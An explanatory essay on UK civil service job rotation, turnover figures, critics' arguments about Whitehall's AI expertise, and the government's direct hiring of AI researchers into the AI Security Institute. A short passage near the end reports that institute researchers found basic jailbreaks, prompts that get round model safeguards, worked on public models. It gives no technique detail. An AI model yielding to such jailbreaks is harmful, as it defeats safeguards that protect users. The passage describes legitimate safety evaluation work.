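# UK civil service generalists, staff churn and the government's AI expertise

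## What is a civil service generalist, and how often do officials change jobs?

The British civil service is the permanent, politically neutral workforce that advises ministers and carries out their policies. It had the equivalent of about 520,000 full-time staff in autumn 2025. Most of them run prisons, pay benefits, collect taxes or check passports, and never deal with ministers. A much smaller group, mostly in the London ministries known collectively as Whitehall, works out government policy on subjects such as pensions, fisheries and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Many people in that group change subject every few years. Critics, including Boris Johnson's former chief adviser Dominic Cummings, say that officials who move this often cannot learn enough about AI to govern it, and that the government should hire people who already know the field.

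Frequent job changes among officials are one possible explanation for a shortage of AI expertise. Pay and hiring rules may instead keep people who understand AI from joining, in which case it hardly matters how long everyone else stays. Or ministers may have access to experts but listen to the wrong ones. The first explanation depends on officials changing jobs often, which researchers can try to measure.

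### Generalists and specialists

A generalist is an official whom the civil service values for skill in the work of government, such as briefing ministers, steering bills through Parliament and weighing conflicting advice. These skills carry over between subjects, so a generalist may take a post in any of them. The government hires specialists for their knowledge of one technical field, such as veterinary medicine or machine learning.

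The civil service groups its staff by skill into "professions". Most generalists are in the policy profession, and technologists are in the government digital and data profession. According to *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly stocktake by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, policy officials make up 6.9% of the service but 26% of its senior managers. Operational delivery, the staff who deal with the public, is by far the largest profession, at 54%.

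In practice, the line between the two kinds of official is blurry. Antonia Romeo, who became cabinet secretary (the head of the civil service) in early 2026, joined in 2000 as an economist on a one-year contract. She then had a very generalist career, working across the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Justice and other departments.

Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, traced the idea of the generalist to 1854. That year, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan reported to the chancellor, William Gladstone, on how to replace a service that ran on patronage. They wanted recruitment by examination, promotion on merit, and a "uniform footing" for first appointments. Romeo credits the uniform footing with creating the generalist. If everyone enters on the same terms, they join the service as a whole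 rather than a single office, and the service can post them anywhere.

The tradition's most famous critic was Lord Fulton, whose committee complained in 1968 that the service still idealised the "gifted layman" who could turn to any subject, and that key officials rarely stayed in a job beyond two or three years. Fulton wanted administrators to specialise in either economic or social policy, and recruiters to prefer graduates with relevant degrees. Harold Wilson's government rejected the preference for relevant degrees and never carried out the plan for specialisation. It mostly reorganised the service instead. A Civil Service Department opened in 1968 and a Civil Service College in 1970, and the old administrative, executive and clerical classes merged in 1971. Margaret Thatcher abolished the department in 1981, and the college, by then renamed, closed in 2012.

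The complaint persisted after the reforms. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* lists the later promises: a 2012 reform plan that acknowledged a major problem, a workforce plan for 2016 to 2020 under which officials were not to "move too frequently from job to job", and a 2021 declaration that raised the subject again. Hill (2026) remarks in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that a reader could mistake Fulton's text for something written today.

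### Why officials move

Pay is a large part of why officials change jobs. Civil servants used to move up a pay scale automatically with each year of service, but the government ended this in the 2010s. Someone who stays in the same job now generally gets little more than the annual award (3.25% in 2025/26), however much better they have become at it. To earn more, they need a promotion or a move to a department that pays more for the same grade. Each department sets its own pay below the senior ranks, and the differences can be large. At the most junior grades, median pay is £38,460 in the Department for Transport and £24,200 in the Ministry of Justice.

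Years of pay restraint strengthened the incentive. Senior officials' pay fell by more than 26% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Departments that could not raise pay offered promotions instead, and advertised the same work at higher grades. The Institute for Government calls this grade inflation and links it to the growth of the two grades just below the senior civil service, from 7% of all officials in 2010 to 17% now.

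Staff can apply for any internal job at any time, and managers have little to offer good officials they want to keep. Moves therefore result from thousands of individual career decisions, and nobody plans where the officials' knowledge ends up.

Hardly anyone defends the pay incentive to change jobs. Romeo told a Commons committee in June 2026 that a system in which "the quickest way to get a pay rise is to move" was "crazy" (Markson, 2026, *Curiosity and 'crazy' pay incentives*). But Romeo also said that the chance to work on many different things was one of the service's great selling points to recruits, and that people should still be able to move around.

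Pay doesn't explain all of this movement, though. In 1968 Fulton found officials leaving jobs after two or three years, even though pay then rose with service. The end of automatic rises gave people a new reason to keep up an existing habit. Promotion matters too, since an ambitious official may reasonably conclude that the top jobs go to people with varied careers. Better pay for staying would probably slow the movement, but I see no reason in this history to expect it to stop.

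### How many move

Turnover, or churn, is the share of staff who leave the civil service or move to another department (an internal transfer) in a given year. Moves within a department do not count as turnover, and no published figure includes them. An example is an official going from AI policy to telecoms policy inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the government's AI safety work.

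The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (January 2019) is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of excessive turnover. It put the figure at up to £74 million a year, counting recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is a small sum for a workforce of more than 400,000, at less than £200 a head. The more serious criticism of turnover concerns harms that the estimate leaves out, such as the changes of leadership that contributed to the problems with the Universal Credit benefits reform, and the loss of institutional memory, meaning what a team knows about its subject and what it has already tried. These harms are plausible and could cost far more, but the evidence for them comes from individual cases, with no overall estimate.

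Several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, were losing a quarter of their staff each year. The staff of the Treasury's welfare policy team and the housing ministry's homelessness team changed almost entirely in three years.

After publication, the Institute corrected the study's best-remembered finding, that managers stay in post for less than two years. The Cabinet Office had pointed out that the figure was the average time senior civil servants had been in post so far, not the total time they stayed. If every senior official stayed exactly four years and start dates were spread evenly, the average time in post on any given day would be two years, so the corrected figure is compatible with full stays of nearly four years. A second correction clarified that the count for seven departments that had lost 30% or more of their senior officials in a year included people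 who left the civil service altogether, as well as those who moved to other departments.

More recent figures vary widely. Transfers ran at 1% of the workforce in 2010/11 and about 2.5% a year between 2017 and 2021, then nearly doubled as the pandemic eased. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* gives a record 5.2% for 2023/24. For the following year, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser (2025)* (2025) shows 549,660 people in post, 38,610 who left the service and 10,200 who left their department but stayed in the service. The table combines these figures and includes some entries calculated by subtraction or division.

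| Year | Left the civil service | Moved to another department | Total turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| 2021/22 | 8.8% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| 2023/24 | 7.5% | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| 2024/25 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 8.9% |

Total turnover fell by 3.8 percentage points in the last of these years, and a drop in transfers accounts for 3.3 of those points. Part of the reason is that transfers were unusually high in 2023/24, when Rishi Sunak's three new departments, including DSIT, were being staffed. But the Institute for Government thinks the drop is too steep for this to explain all of it, and suspects that recruitment freezes also contributed.

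In a Whitehall hiring freeze, a department typically advertises fewer jobs and offers them to its own staff first, rather than stopping hiring altogether. Officials who want to move then have fewer openings in other departments and a better chance of one in their own. If they move within their department, their old team still loses them, but the turnover figures don't count the move. Measured churn could therefore fall while actual churn stayed level or rose. Nobody outside government can check this, because data on moves within departments is not public. The number of people joining the civil service fell by over 30% in the year to March 2025, which is consistent with the freeze explanation but doesn't prove it.

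*Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) reports turnover of 6.9% for 2025/26, a five-year low. This figure covers only people who left the civil service, so it can't be compared with the 8.9% figure. The comparable figure for the year before is 7.0%, so the rate barely changed. The Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026) confirms that the annual release covers people entering and leaving the service, and that transfers count as neither.

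Averages for the whole service can also mislead. Over half of all staff work in operational delivery, so the averages mostly reflect the careers of prison officers and jobcentre staff, who transfer less. Small policy departments in London have higher turnover, partly because the next job may be nearby. Fewer than 1% of officials in the Scottish and Welsh governments move elsewhere in the civil service each year. The Department for Transport lost 14.7% of its staff in 2024/25, compared with 8.9% for the service as a whole.

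If a share *r* of a team leaves every year, and each member is equally likely to go, the share of the original team still there after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At the 25% rate that *Moving on* found in the Treasury, 42% would still be there after three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). At 8.9%, 76% would. In a team of ten, about four people would remember how the policy began at the higher rate, compared with seven or eight at the lower rate.

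Some people change jobs more often than others, so the same few posts may empty repeatedly while a core of staff stays, leaving more of the original team than the formula predicts. Internal moves have the opposite effect. If a further 15% of the team left each year for other jobs in the same department, the team with the 8.9% rate would keep only 44% of its members after three years, hardly more than the Treasury team. The 15% is invented, but internal moves must have had a similar effect on the Treasury's welfare team. To be down to a tenth of its original members after three years, a team has to lose about 54% of its people annually, more than double the department's own rate.

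### Attempts to slow the movement down

The most direct remedy is to pay people more for staying. The digital and data profession already has pay progression, so high performers can earn more each year in the same role. For senior officials generally, the government was planning pay linked to capability by 2022, but in October 2025 the Cabinet Office was still exploring pay progression for them.

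Another approach is to ask officials to stay for a set time. The Foreign Office has minimum terms for some roles and some of the lowest turnover of any department. The Institute for Government says the terms "may be helping", but the Foreign Office has historically had low turnover anyway, and diplomacy is an unusual career. Elsewhere, the government began attaching expected minimum stays to newly advertised senior jobs after 2021. These are not contractual, so officials can still leave early for a better offer. The Institute wants both pay progression and minimum terms across the whole service, or at least a proper evaluation of the places that have them.

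Any decision on this might belong in the civil service's strategic workforce plan, which is supposed to set out what staff the government needs and how it will get them. The plan was due in summer 2025, then by the end of 2025, then in the first half of 2026. In February 2026 ministers still expected it in "the first part of this year" (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2026), but by April they said only "this year" (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Service*, 2026). There was no sign of the plan in early December, so it is not known what, if anything, it will propose on churn.

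Ministers say they are waiting because departments must finish their own workforce plans first. This follows from how the civil service divides responsibility for staffing. *Government workforce planning lessons learned* (2026), a report by the NAO, Parliament's spending watchdog, explains that departments employ officials and plan their own staffing, while the Cabinet Office oversees the service as a whole. This arrangement is awkward for managing churn because one department can benefit by recruiting a good official from another, which is left worse off.

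## Why would moving officials around keep government from understanding AI?

Critics of Whitehall were complaining about frequent moves long before anyone in government worried about AI. To turn the complaint into an argument about AI, they need some further claims. Pieced together from several critics, who would not all accept every part of it, the argument runs like this:

1. Knowledge of AI takes years of practice to acquire, and it dates quickly.
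2. Officials who change subject every few years cannot acquire it.
3. Without it, the government cannot judge what AI companies claim, or tell good advisers from bad ones.
4. So the government must hire AI specialists and keep them.

Cummings and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, supply much of this, but they supply different parts.

### Cummings and the "shuffled" officials

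In January 2020, Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, economists, policy experts and "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. In the part about policy experts, he complained that officials are "shuffled such that they either do not acquire expertise" or have to leave areas they really know. His example was someone in charge of special needs education one Friday and budgets the next week.

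He accepted that running a large organisation, whether Coca-Cola or Apple, takes some general skills, and that it is natural to move future general managers around. But he complained that Whitehall does this too much and fails to train people in general management. He even called experience "often over-rated", pointing out that Ajit Jain had never worked in insurance when Warren Buffett hired him to turn round an insurance business in 1986. Jain then stayed in insurance for decades, however, so his example supports leaving able people in place more than it supports hiring people who already know the field.

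AI comes up in a different part of the advert. Cummings wanted mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who could program, because his team would use machine learning. They were to help with forecasting and with how ministers make decisions. The job did not include overseeing AI companies, and Cummings did not blame the shortage of people with these skills on moving officials around. He also asked applicants to commit to at least two years, about as long as the postings that Lord Fulton thought too short in 1968.

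In *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, Haddon replied that Cummings was right about a good deal, but that building a new team in Downing Street is far easier than reforming the civil service. Departments do much of their own recruiting, so a change will last only if their ministers support it, or at least don't oppose it.

### The Tony Blair Institute and the private labs

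The Institute was more concerned with where people with AI expertise work. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report that Blair published that June with the former Conservative leader William Hague, argued that very few people have the experience needed to develop advanced AI. It said most of them work in private labs and "definitely not in the Whitehall system".

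They argue that it is hard to catch up on AI from outside partly because the field advances mainly by tinkering and experiment, without an overarching theory. Even developers don't know everything their systems can do. An official can't prepare just by reading a textbook, as they might before taking over a team that deals with bridge safety, for example.

The field also moves fast. The computing power that developers used to train the leading models was doubling about every six months, according to the report. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold during a two-year posting. An official who held an AI job from summer 2020 to summer 2022 would have left before ChatGPT came out.

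Macon-Cooney and colleagues also state the claim about judging companies most clearly. They wrote that the government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict", and that its existing AI bodies lacked the expertise to scrutinise the leading labs. They wanted the new Foundation Model Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, choose its own staff and be protected from normal Whitehall processes. They also proposed "tours of duty", in which technical experts and executives from AI companies would spend a year in government and senior officials would spend a year in the companies.

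How long officials stay in post makes little difference if the people who understand AI have never worked in government.

Blair and Hague (2023) came a little closer in *A New National Purpose*, an earlier report with the same main title, published that February. They objected to generalists making detailed decisions about science spending and then auditing the results, and wrote that the civil service did not "have or produce" the expertise it needed. The obstacles they described were six-month recruitment processes and pay controls dating from 2010, though the word "produce" might suggest a criticism of civil service careers. Their complaint about generalists would apply equally to one who had spent fifteen years in the same Treasury team.

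The Institute's later work continues in this direction. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, a joint paper with the AI company Faculty, Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues (2024) proposed paying AI staff at least 75% of the private-sector rate, simplifying applications and setting up two-way secondments. They estimated the salary bill at around £110 million a year. They also asked for an urgent review of civil service careers, but mainly to prepare the workforce for using AI. Most of the specialists they wanted would build tools for public services, which is a different job from checking a frontier AI company's claims. In *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, Large and Wain (2026) blame poor public services on an outdated operating model that relies too much on labour and reacts too late.

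The Institute mostly argues that expertise never enters government. The argument that government loses expertise by moving people comes from Cummings and, in more detail, from the Institute for Government. Its researchers found a culture that values generalists who move quickly above people who develop expertise. They also argue, in *Opening up* (Urban and Thomas, 2022), that the civil service lacks technical expertise and should hire more specialists from outside.

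The two cases partly conflict. If knowledge of AI dates quickly, a specialist who leaves a lab for Whitehall starts to fall behind immediately, and keeping that person for ten years may leave the government with someone whose knowledge of models is ten years old. One-year tours would bring in fresher knowledge, but they are also a form of rotation, and a faster one than Cummings complained about. Someone who spends the first three months of a tour learning how a bill gets through Parliament has only nine months left to contribute.

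The government could avoid this problem by keeping some specialists for years, giving them time and equipment to do research, and bringing in others for short periods. That would cost more than either approach alone. Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2023, with a permanent national AI laboratory alongside the tours of duty.

How much an official needs to know also matters. Building a frontier model takes rare experience, but a policy adviser may need only enough knowledge to follow a technical argument and notice when a company has dodged a question. Cummings set a similar standard for his own mathematicians, who didn't have to be expert in all the mathematics in the papers he listed as long as they could study and understand it. A capable official might reach that level in a year or two of steady work, and rotation would then remove people just as they became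 useful. If the job takes ten years in a lab, longer postings won't produce anyone who can do it. None of these critics measured which is closer to the truth.

### The specialists missed it too

The examples in the June 2023 report suggest that more specialists alone may not solve the problem. Macon-Cooney and colleagues complained that the government's advisory channels missed the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. They added that the latest AI strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) made little or no mention of large language models.

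Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute are staffed by specialists, not generalists on two-year postings. The AI Council, which advised ministers and which the report wanted to abolish, was also made up of outside experts. On this account, these specialists were looking at the wrong part of their own field.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued that many senior academics had made their careers in other approaches because neural networks had been out of favour until about a decade earlier, particularly in Britain. They compared this to the 1950s, when molecular biology displaced the biochemical approach. They concluded that the government should stop relying on senior professors, listen more to the leading companies and younger researchers, and wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work to pay for the new laboratory.

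Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, rejected this. In a statement to Times Higher Education, he said the Blair Institute had not sought a wide range of opinions and had made "ill-informed comments" about the Turing. He pointed to its work with industry, the public sector and charities. He also said the government needed a trusted adviser, and that the Turing was well placed to be one because it could draw on experts from across the country.

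Smith had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the statement didn't address the specific charge about language models, but it raised a fair point about where else the government would find expertise. Google-owned DeepMind produced the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020, according to an analysis that Times Higher Education cited. If expertise is that concentrated, replacing the professors with people closer to the frontier means relying heavily on one company and others like it.

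The Blair Institute recognised this problem. It wanted a code of conduct for the tours of duty to limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, but insisted that the code not be onerous. It also wanted a public laboratory, partly so that the government would have advice from people with no stake in the companies.

Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior official who had led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to their old job in DSIT. Shone called this a potential loophole in the rules on how former officials use their connections. Faculty also placed a member of staff in the department.

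A defender of the original argument could reply that the government needs knowledgeable officials so that it can choose between experts. Someone who had followed AI for years might have noticed that the most impressive results were coming from a few companies, and that the official advisers hardly mentioned them. Fulton similarly wrote that generalists' lack of depth "obstructs the establishment of fruitful contacts with sources of expert advice".

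Keeping officials in post longer could plausibly help, but it can't be relied on. An official who had worked on AI policy from 2012 to 2022 would have got to know the field's established experts, many of whom in Britain were the professors the Blair Institute later criticised. Ten years of contact with the wrong experts might have made the official more confident in them. Staying in post helps if officials use the time to test what their advisers tell them, for instance by trying the systems themselves or checking old predictions.

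### Six people who were not AI experts

Cummings had himself praised an AI project that non-specialists started. In a March 2019 blog post, *On the referendum #31*, he quoted at length from an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about Project Maven, an urgent Pentagon programme. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and Maven was meant to supply software to identify vehicles, people and activities in the footage.

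Its six founding members "were not experts in AI or even computer science". They began by building partnerships with AI experts in companies and universities and with the analysts who would use the software. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train it. Analysts tried early versions and told the developers what was wrong. The first algorithms reached analysts working on real missions in December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding.

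Cummings took this as a lesson about management. He wrote that the Pentagon had plenty of technical ideas available and that the hard part was overcoming its own bureaucracy. If he was right, six good organisers free to work with anyone they liked achieved more than a department full of specialists would have under the usual rules, which sounds like a case for better generalists.

But Maven's task was easier than an AI regulator's. An analyst could watch the same footage as the software and see whether it had counted the cars correctly. Suppose a company tells DSIT that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Officials have no comparable way to check the claim, and the company knows far more about the model than they do and wants to sell it. The Pentagon's partners were its suppliers, and it could reject what they made if it didn't work. A regulator that depends on a company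 to understand that company's product is in a much weaker position. People who aren't experts can probably buy AI well with the right help, but to regulate it they need some help from outside the industry.

### Policy work as a specialism

Some defenders of generalists argue that generalists do have a specialism. At an Institute for Government event in February 2025, Tamara Finkelstein, the head of the policy profession, said generalists have always had specific skills, such as getting things done in a complicated institution. Patrick Vallance, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, agreed and wanted people to recognise policy work as a specialism. Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government said Singapore's senior officials are specialists in the business of government.

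Vallance also thought it useful for officials to move around and try different things. Maniam said that a healthy amount of movement corrects "turf-minded decision-making", since officials who have worked in several places are less inclined to defend one of them.

This matters for AI because so many departments deal with it. A rule about AI in medical devices concerns the health department, one about deepfakes concerns the Home Office, and both may concern DSIT. A machine learning researcher who has just arrived from a lab won't know whom to call in the Home Office. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the AI taskforce would have to work with the rest of Whitehall much more than the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce had, and that this would be a challenge.

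However, the panel did not defend the current rate of movement. Grama and Thomas report in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome* that staff turnover was a prominent theme of the discussion. Finkelstein said that senior officials who move too often fail to develop deep knowledge of their subject or strong relationships with experts. Singapore had lengthened the postings of its top officials, and Maniam said the outside groups who deal with them "have actually loved this". Grama and Thomas concluded that the policy profession needs less turnover and more subject knowledge, partly so that officials can check the output of language models.

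As a compromise, Finkelstein proposed "policy anchors", communities of officials who specialise in one broad area, with climate and environment as an early example. An official anchored in AI could move from DSIT to the Home Office to the Cabinet Office and work on AI in all three. The official would gain the breadth that Vallance and Maniam value without the loss of subject knowledge that worried Cummings. Each move would still count as churn in the turnover figures, even though the government had kept the expertise.

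Collins (2025), in *New development*, traces the idea to a 1993 official report that proposed "career anchors". The Cabinet Office accepted the proposal in 1994, made little progress over the next ten years, and revived it in 2004. Collins thinks the latest attempt will also struggle unless pay and promotion start to reward people for specialising, and doubts that the policy profession's leaders can make that change without serious attention from ministers.

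Ministers may not be in a hurry to slow this turnover. PoliticsHome's *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state* argues that the system suits the way politicians like to work, since they typically spend only about two years in a job themselves. A minister who is new to AI needs someone to explain it quickly and in plain language, which a good generalist can do. But if the official is also new, neither of them will know what the companies promised the previous minister.

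### Technocracy

In a June 2020 lecture, Michael Gove, then the Cabinet Office minister, complained about the "whirligig" of civil service postings, asked for "deep, domain-specific, knowledge", and wanted more decision-makers to be comfortable with Bayesian statistics. Academic critics responding to the lecture worried instead that governments captivated by expertise would treat political choices as technical ones.

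David Blunkett, a former Labour home secretary, and Matthew Flinders, a political scientist, thought that much of the lecture came from Cummings (*The Privilege of Public Service and the Dangers of Populist Technocracy*, 2021). They accepted the complaint about rotation, calling it a "hoary old chestnut" that few people would dispute, but objected to the idea that a government can solve social problems by giving the right experts the right data. People disagree about what they want as well as about what works, and Blunkett and Flinders argued that deep knowledge is of little benefit without breadth and perspective.

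Expertise can also shut people out of an argument. *Speaking Truth to Power and Power to Truth* (2022), an article on the lessons of the pandemic, argues that technical language gives those who can speak it power over those who can't.

The Conversation's *Time to ditch Dominic Cummings’ technocratic, mechanical vision of government* cites the exam results of August 2020 as a warning. The pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting their exams, so an algorithm helped to set their grades. After a public outcry, Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". This is a good example of a government trusting a model too much, but it could equally support the case for more technical expertise in government, since ministers with better statistical advice might have foreseen the problems.

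AI policy includes many questions that technical knowledge can't settle. Macon-Cooney and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments consider banning AI that impersonates specific people without permission. A machine learning researcher can say whether such a ban would be easy to evade, but has no special authority on whether it should cover satire.

Keeping an official in an AI job for five years instead of two gives nobody new power, so the technocracy objection is a weak argument against the complaint about rotation. It applies better to some of the proposed remedies. In February 2023 Blair and Hague proposed appointing outside experts as "executive ministers", who would run programmes and answer to Parliament without having been elected to it. The AI taskforce in their June report would have reported directly to the prime minister and avoided the Treasury's usual checks on spending.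 Such a unit can move quickly, partly because other departments get fewer chances to object.

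## What happened when the government hired AI researchers directly?

From 2023 the government recruited AI researchers from companies and universities, as the critics wanted. They joined a new unit in DSIT, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which already existed when the Blair Institute's June 2023 report suggested how to run it. The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both institute names are abbreviated to AISI.

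### From one researcher to a hundred

In June 2023 only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. When the report came out in September, after 11 weeks of hiring, the Taskforce's own researchers had over 50 years of experience between them.

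In *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the unit's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, put its researchers' combined experience at 150 years by the end of October. Hogarth's next report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), reported 168 years of experience and 23 technical researchers, and set a target of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted over 30 researchers that May.

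| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (all of DSIT) | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| June 2026 | over 100 technical staff | not given |

In May 2024, AISI still needed up to 20 more researchers to reach the bottom of its target range, with seven months left. It's unclear whether it hired them in time. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, including over 100 technical staff, a looser category than researchers.

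Hogarth called the combined years of experience AISI's core performance measure, but it is a poor one. A team of 23 adds nearly two years to the total every month without hiring anyone. One senior recruit can also raise it a lot. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind in early 2024, had eight years in machine learning, equal to almost half of the 18-year rise between November and January. The first report doesn't specify whether a part-time professor's experience counted in full. The total also doesn't measure whether ministers listen to the researchers.

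Still, going from one researcher to over 30 in less than a year is a large increase. Staff moving between jobs can't explain why DSIT had so few AI researchers before, because it had hardly any to lose.

### What the unit offered recruits

Hogarth came from outside government and reported jointly to the prime minister and the secretary of state for science. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the unit deep access to their models, and a data science team in Downing Street helped provide computing power. The aim was to give government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would have had at a leading company.

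Some recruits could keep their old jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment.

The unit also gained expertise through partnerships. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, worked with it to assess risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked with it on cyber threats. By February 2024 the unit had over 20 partner organisations.

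Pay was the weak part of the government's offer to AI researchers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the taskforce's second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. This appeals most to researchers who already worry about those risks, and several early recruits came from organisations focused on them, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Such recruits suited the taskforce's work, but a government that wanted advice on, say, AI and wages would have needed to look elsewhere.

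Blair and Hague had wanted the Taskforce exempted from the Treasury's usual spending checks, but it remained subject to them. DSIT's most senior official was still responsible for the Taskforce's spending, and its recruits came under the department's ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after government. The Taskforce therefore completed its first burst of hiring without the exemption, although the prime minister's personal interest may have removed some of the same obstacles.

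### A faster way in

AISI later got help with the hiring rules. The law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, and AI researchers weren't willing to wait for that process. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted normally start work about a week after applying. Blair and Hague had complained of government recruitment taking six months.

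The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions to open competition. It piloted "Class Approvals" with AISI. These let AISI recruit a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and selection method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and then let DSIT make more of these appointments.

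The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* says that some exceptions are necessary because the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in a field, and gives AI as its example. The Commission oversees civil service recruitment, and its statement is unusually direct support for the view that AI expertise never enters government.

These exceptions are temporary, however. In a letter to heads of department, Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, said that initial approvals last up to two years. A researcher hired this way may therefore be appointed for no longer than the generalists whom Fulton criticised stayed in one post. Some will stay longer, but this quick route for hiring specialists can also create turnover.

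The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while applicants for its other jobs must meet the normal civil service nationality requirements.

### What it paid

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for two leaders with equal standing. *Director AISI* offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for running policy, national security work and operations. *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000 for someone with a significant body of frontier AI research. The researcher's minimum salary was £67,500 above the director's maximum.

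So the civil service can pay one specialist far more than the official who shares the top job, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still describe AISI's salaries as lower than the private sector's. They also credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government, but the evidence they link to is the Civil Service Commission's own account of a scheme the Commission helped to design.

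The adverts gave an expected minimum stay of three years for the director and one year for the chief research officer. It is odd that the government asked the specialist for the shorter commitment, since the usual complaint is that generalists leave too soon. Perhaps AISI thought few leading researchers would promise more. The Blair Institute also had one-year stays in mind for its "tours of duty".

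### The generalists who ran it

The Taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, had the kind of career Cummings complained about. His previous roles were not about AI. He had led teams working on Brexit negotiations and legislation, run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and then led the prime minister's domestic private office, which manages the flow of advice and decisions on home affairs.

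Hogarth wanted Ilott because he was known across Whitehall for recruiting and shaping good teams. Hogarth compared Ilott's energy to that of General Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, and admitted that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'" himself. The researchers needed someone who already could. Project Maven's organisers also brought in AI experts without being experts themselves.

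This division of labour has lasted. Only slightly more than half of the AI Security Institute's staff are technical. The institute advertised for a strategy lead on £54,415 and asked for a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, and preferably experience in a minister's or top official's private office. Even applicants for the director's job did not need to know much about AI if they could show that they pick up technical subjects quickly.

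Ilott kept working on AI. By June 2026 he was DSIT's director general for emerging technology and AI, and in August Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. He brought three years' experience of AI policy to the job. Tamara Finkelstein's "policy anchors" are meant to produce careers like his, although one very successful official is weak evidence that they would.

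### Who stayed

AISI has published no retention figures in its progress reports or job adverts, and its headcounts don't show how many people have left. It could have grown from 30 technical staff to 100 by hiring 70 people and losing none, or by hiring 120 and losing 50, which would be serious churn.

The careers of a few senior people are public. Krueger went back to academia and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, was listed as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she and AISI had agreed to find other ways of working together. But Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined at the same time and were still on an AI Security Institute list of leaders in mid-2026, more than two years later.

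Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023, became chief technology officer and later also advised the prime minister on AI. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and become vice-chair. Her three years full-time are no longer than some of the postings Fulton objected to, but they covered most of AISI's existence.

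The director's post has been less settled. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in mid-2026 while AISI looked for a permanent one. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

These are the most visible people in the organisation and may not be typical. The government doesn't issue a press release when a junior researcher leaves for a company after 18 months.

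### What the researchers could do

If a company tells DSIT that its model is safe, AISI's researchers can try to disprove the claim. In April 2024 they tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. They have also tested models before release and written Inspect, free software for running such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities and that several other countries' AI safety institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect.

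Longer postings for generalists would not have produced this work, because an official doesn't learn to write the tests by briefing ministers on AI, even for five years.

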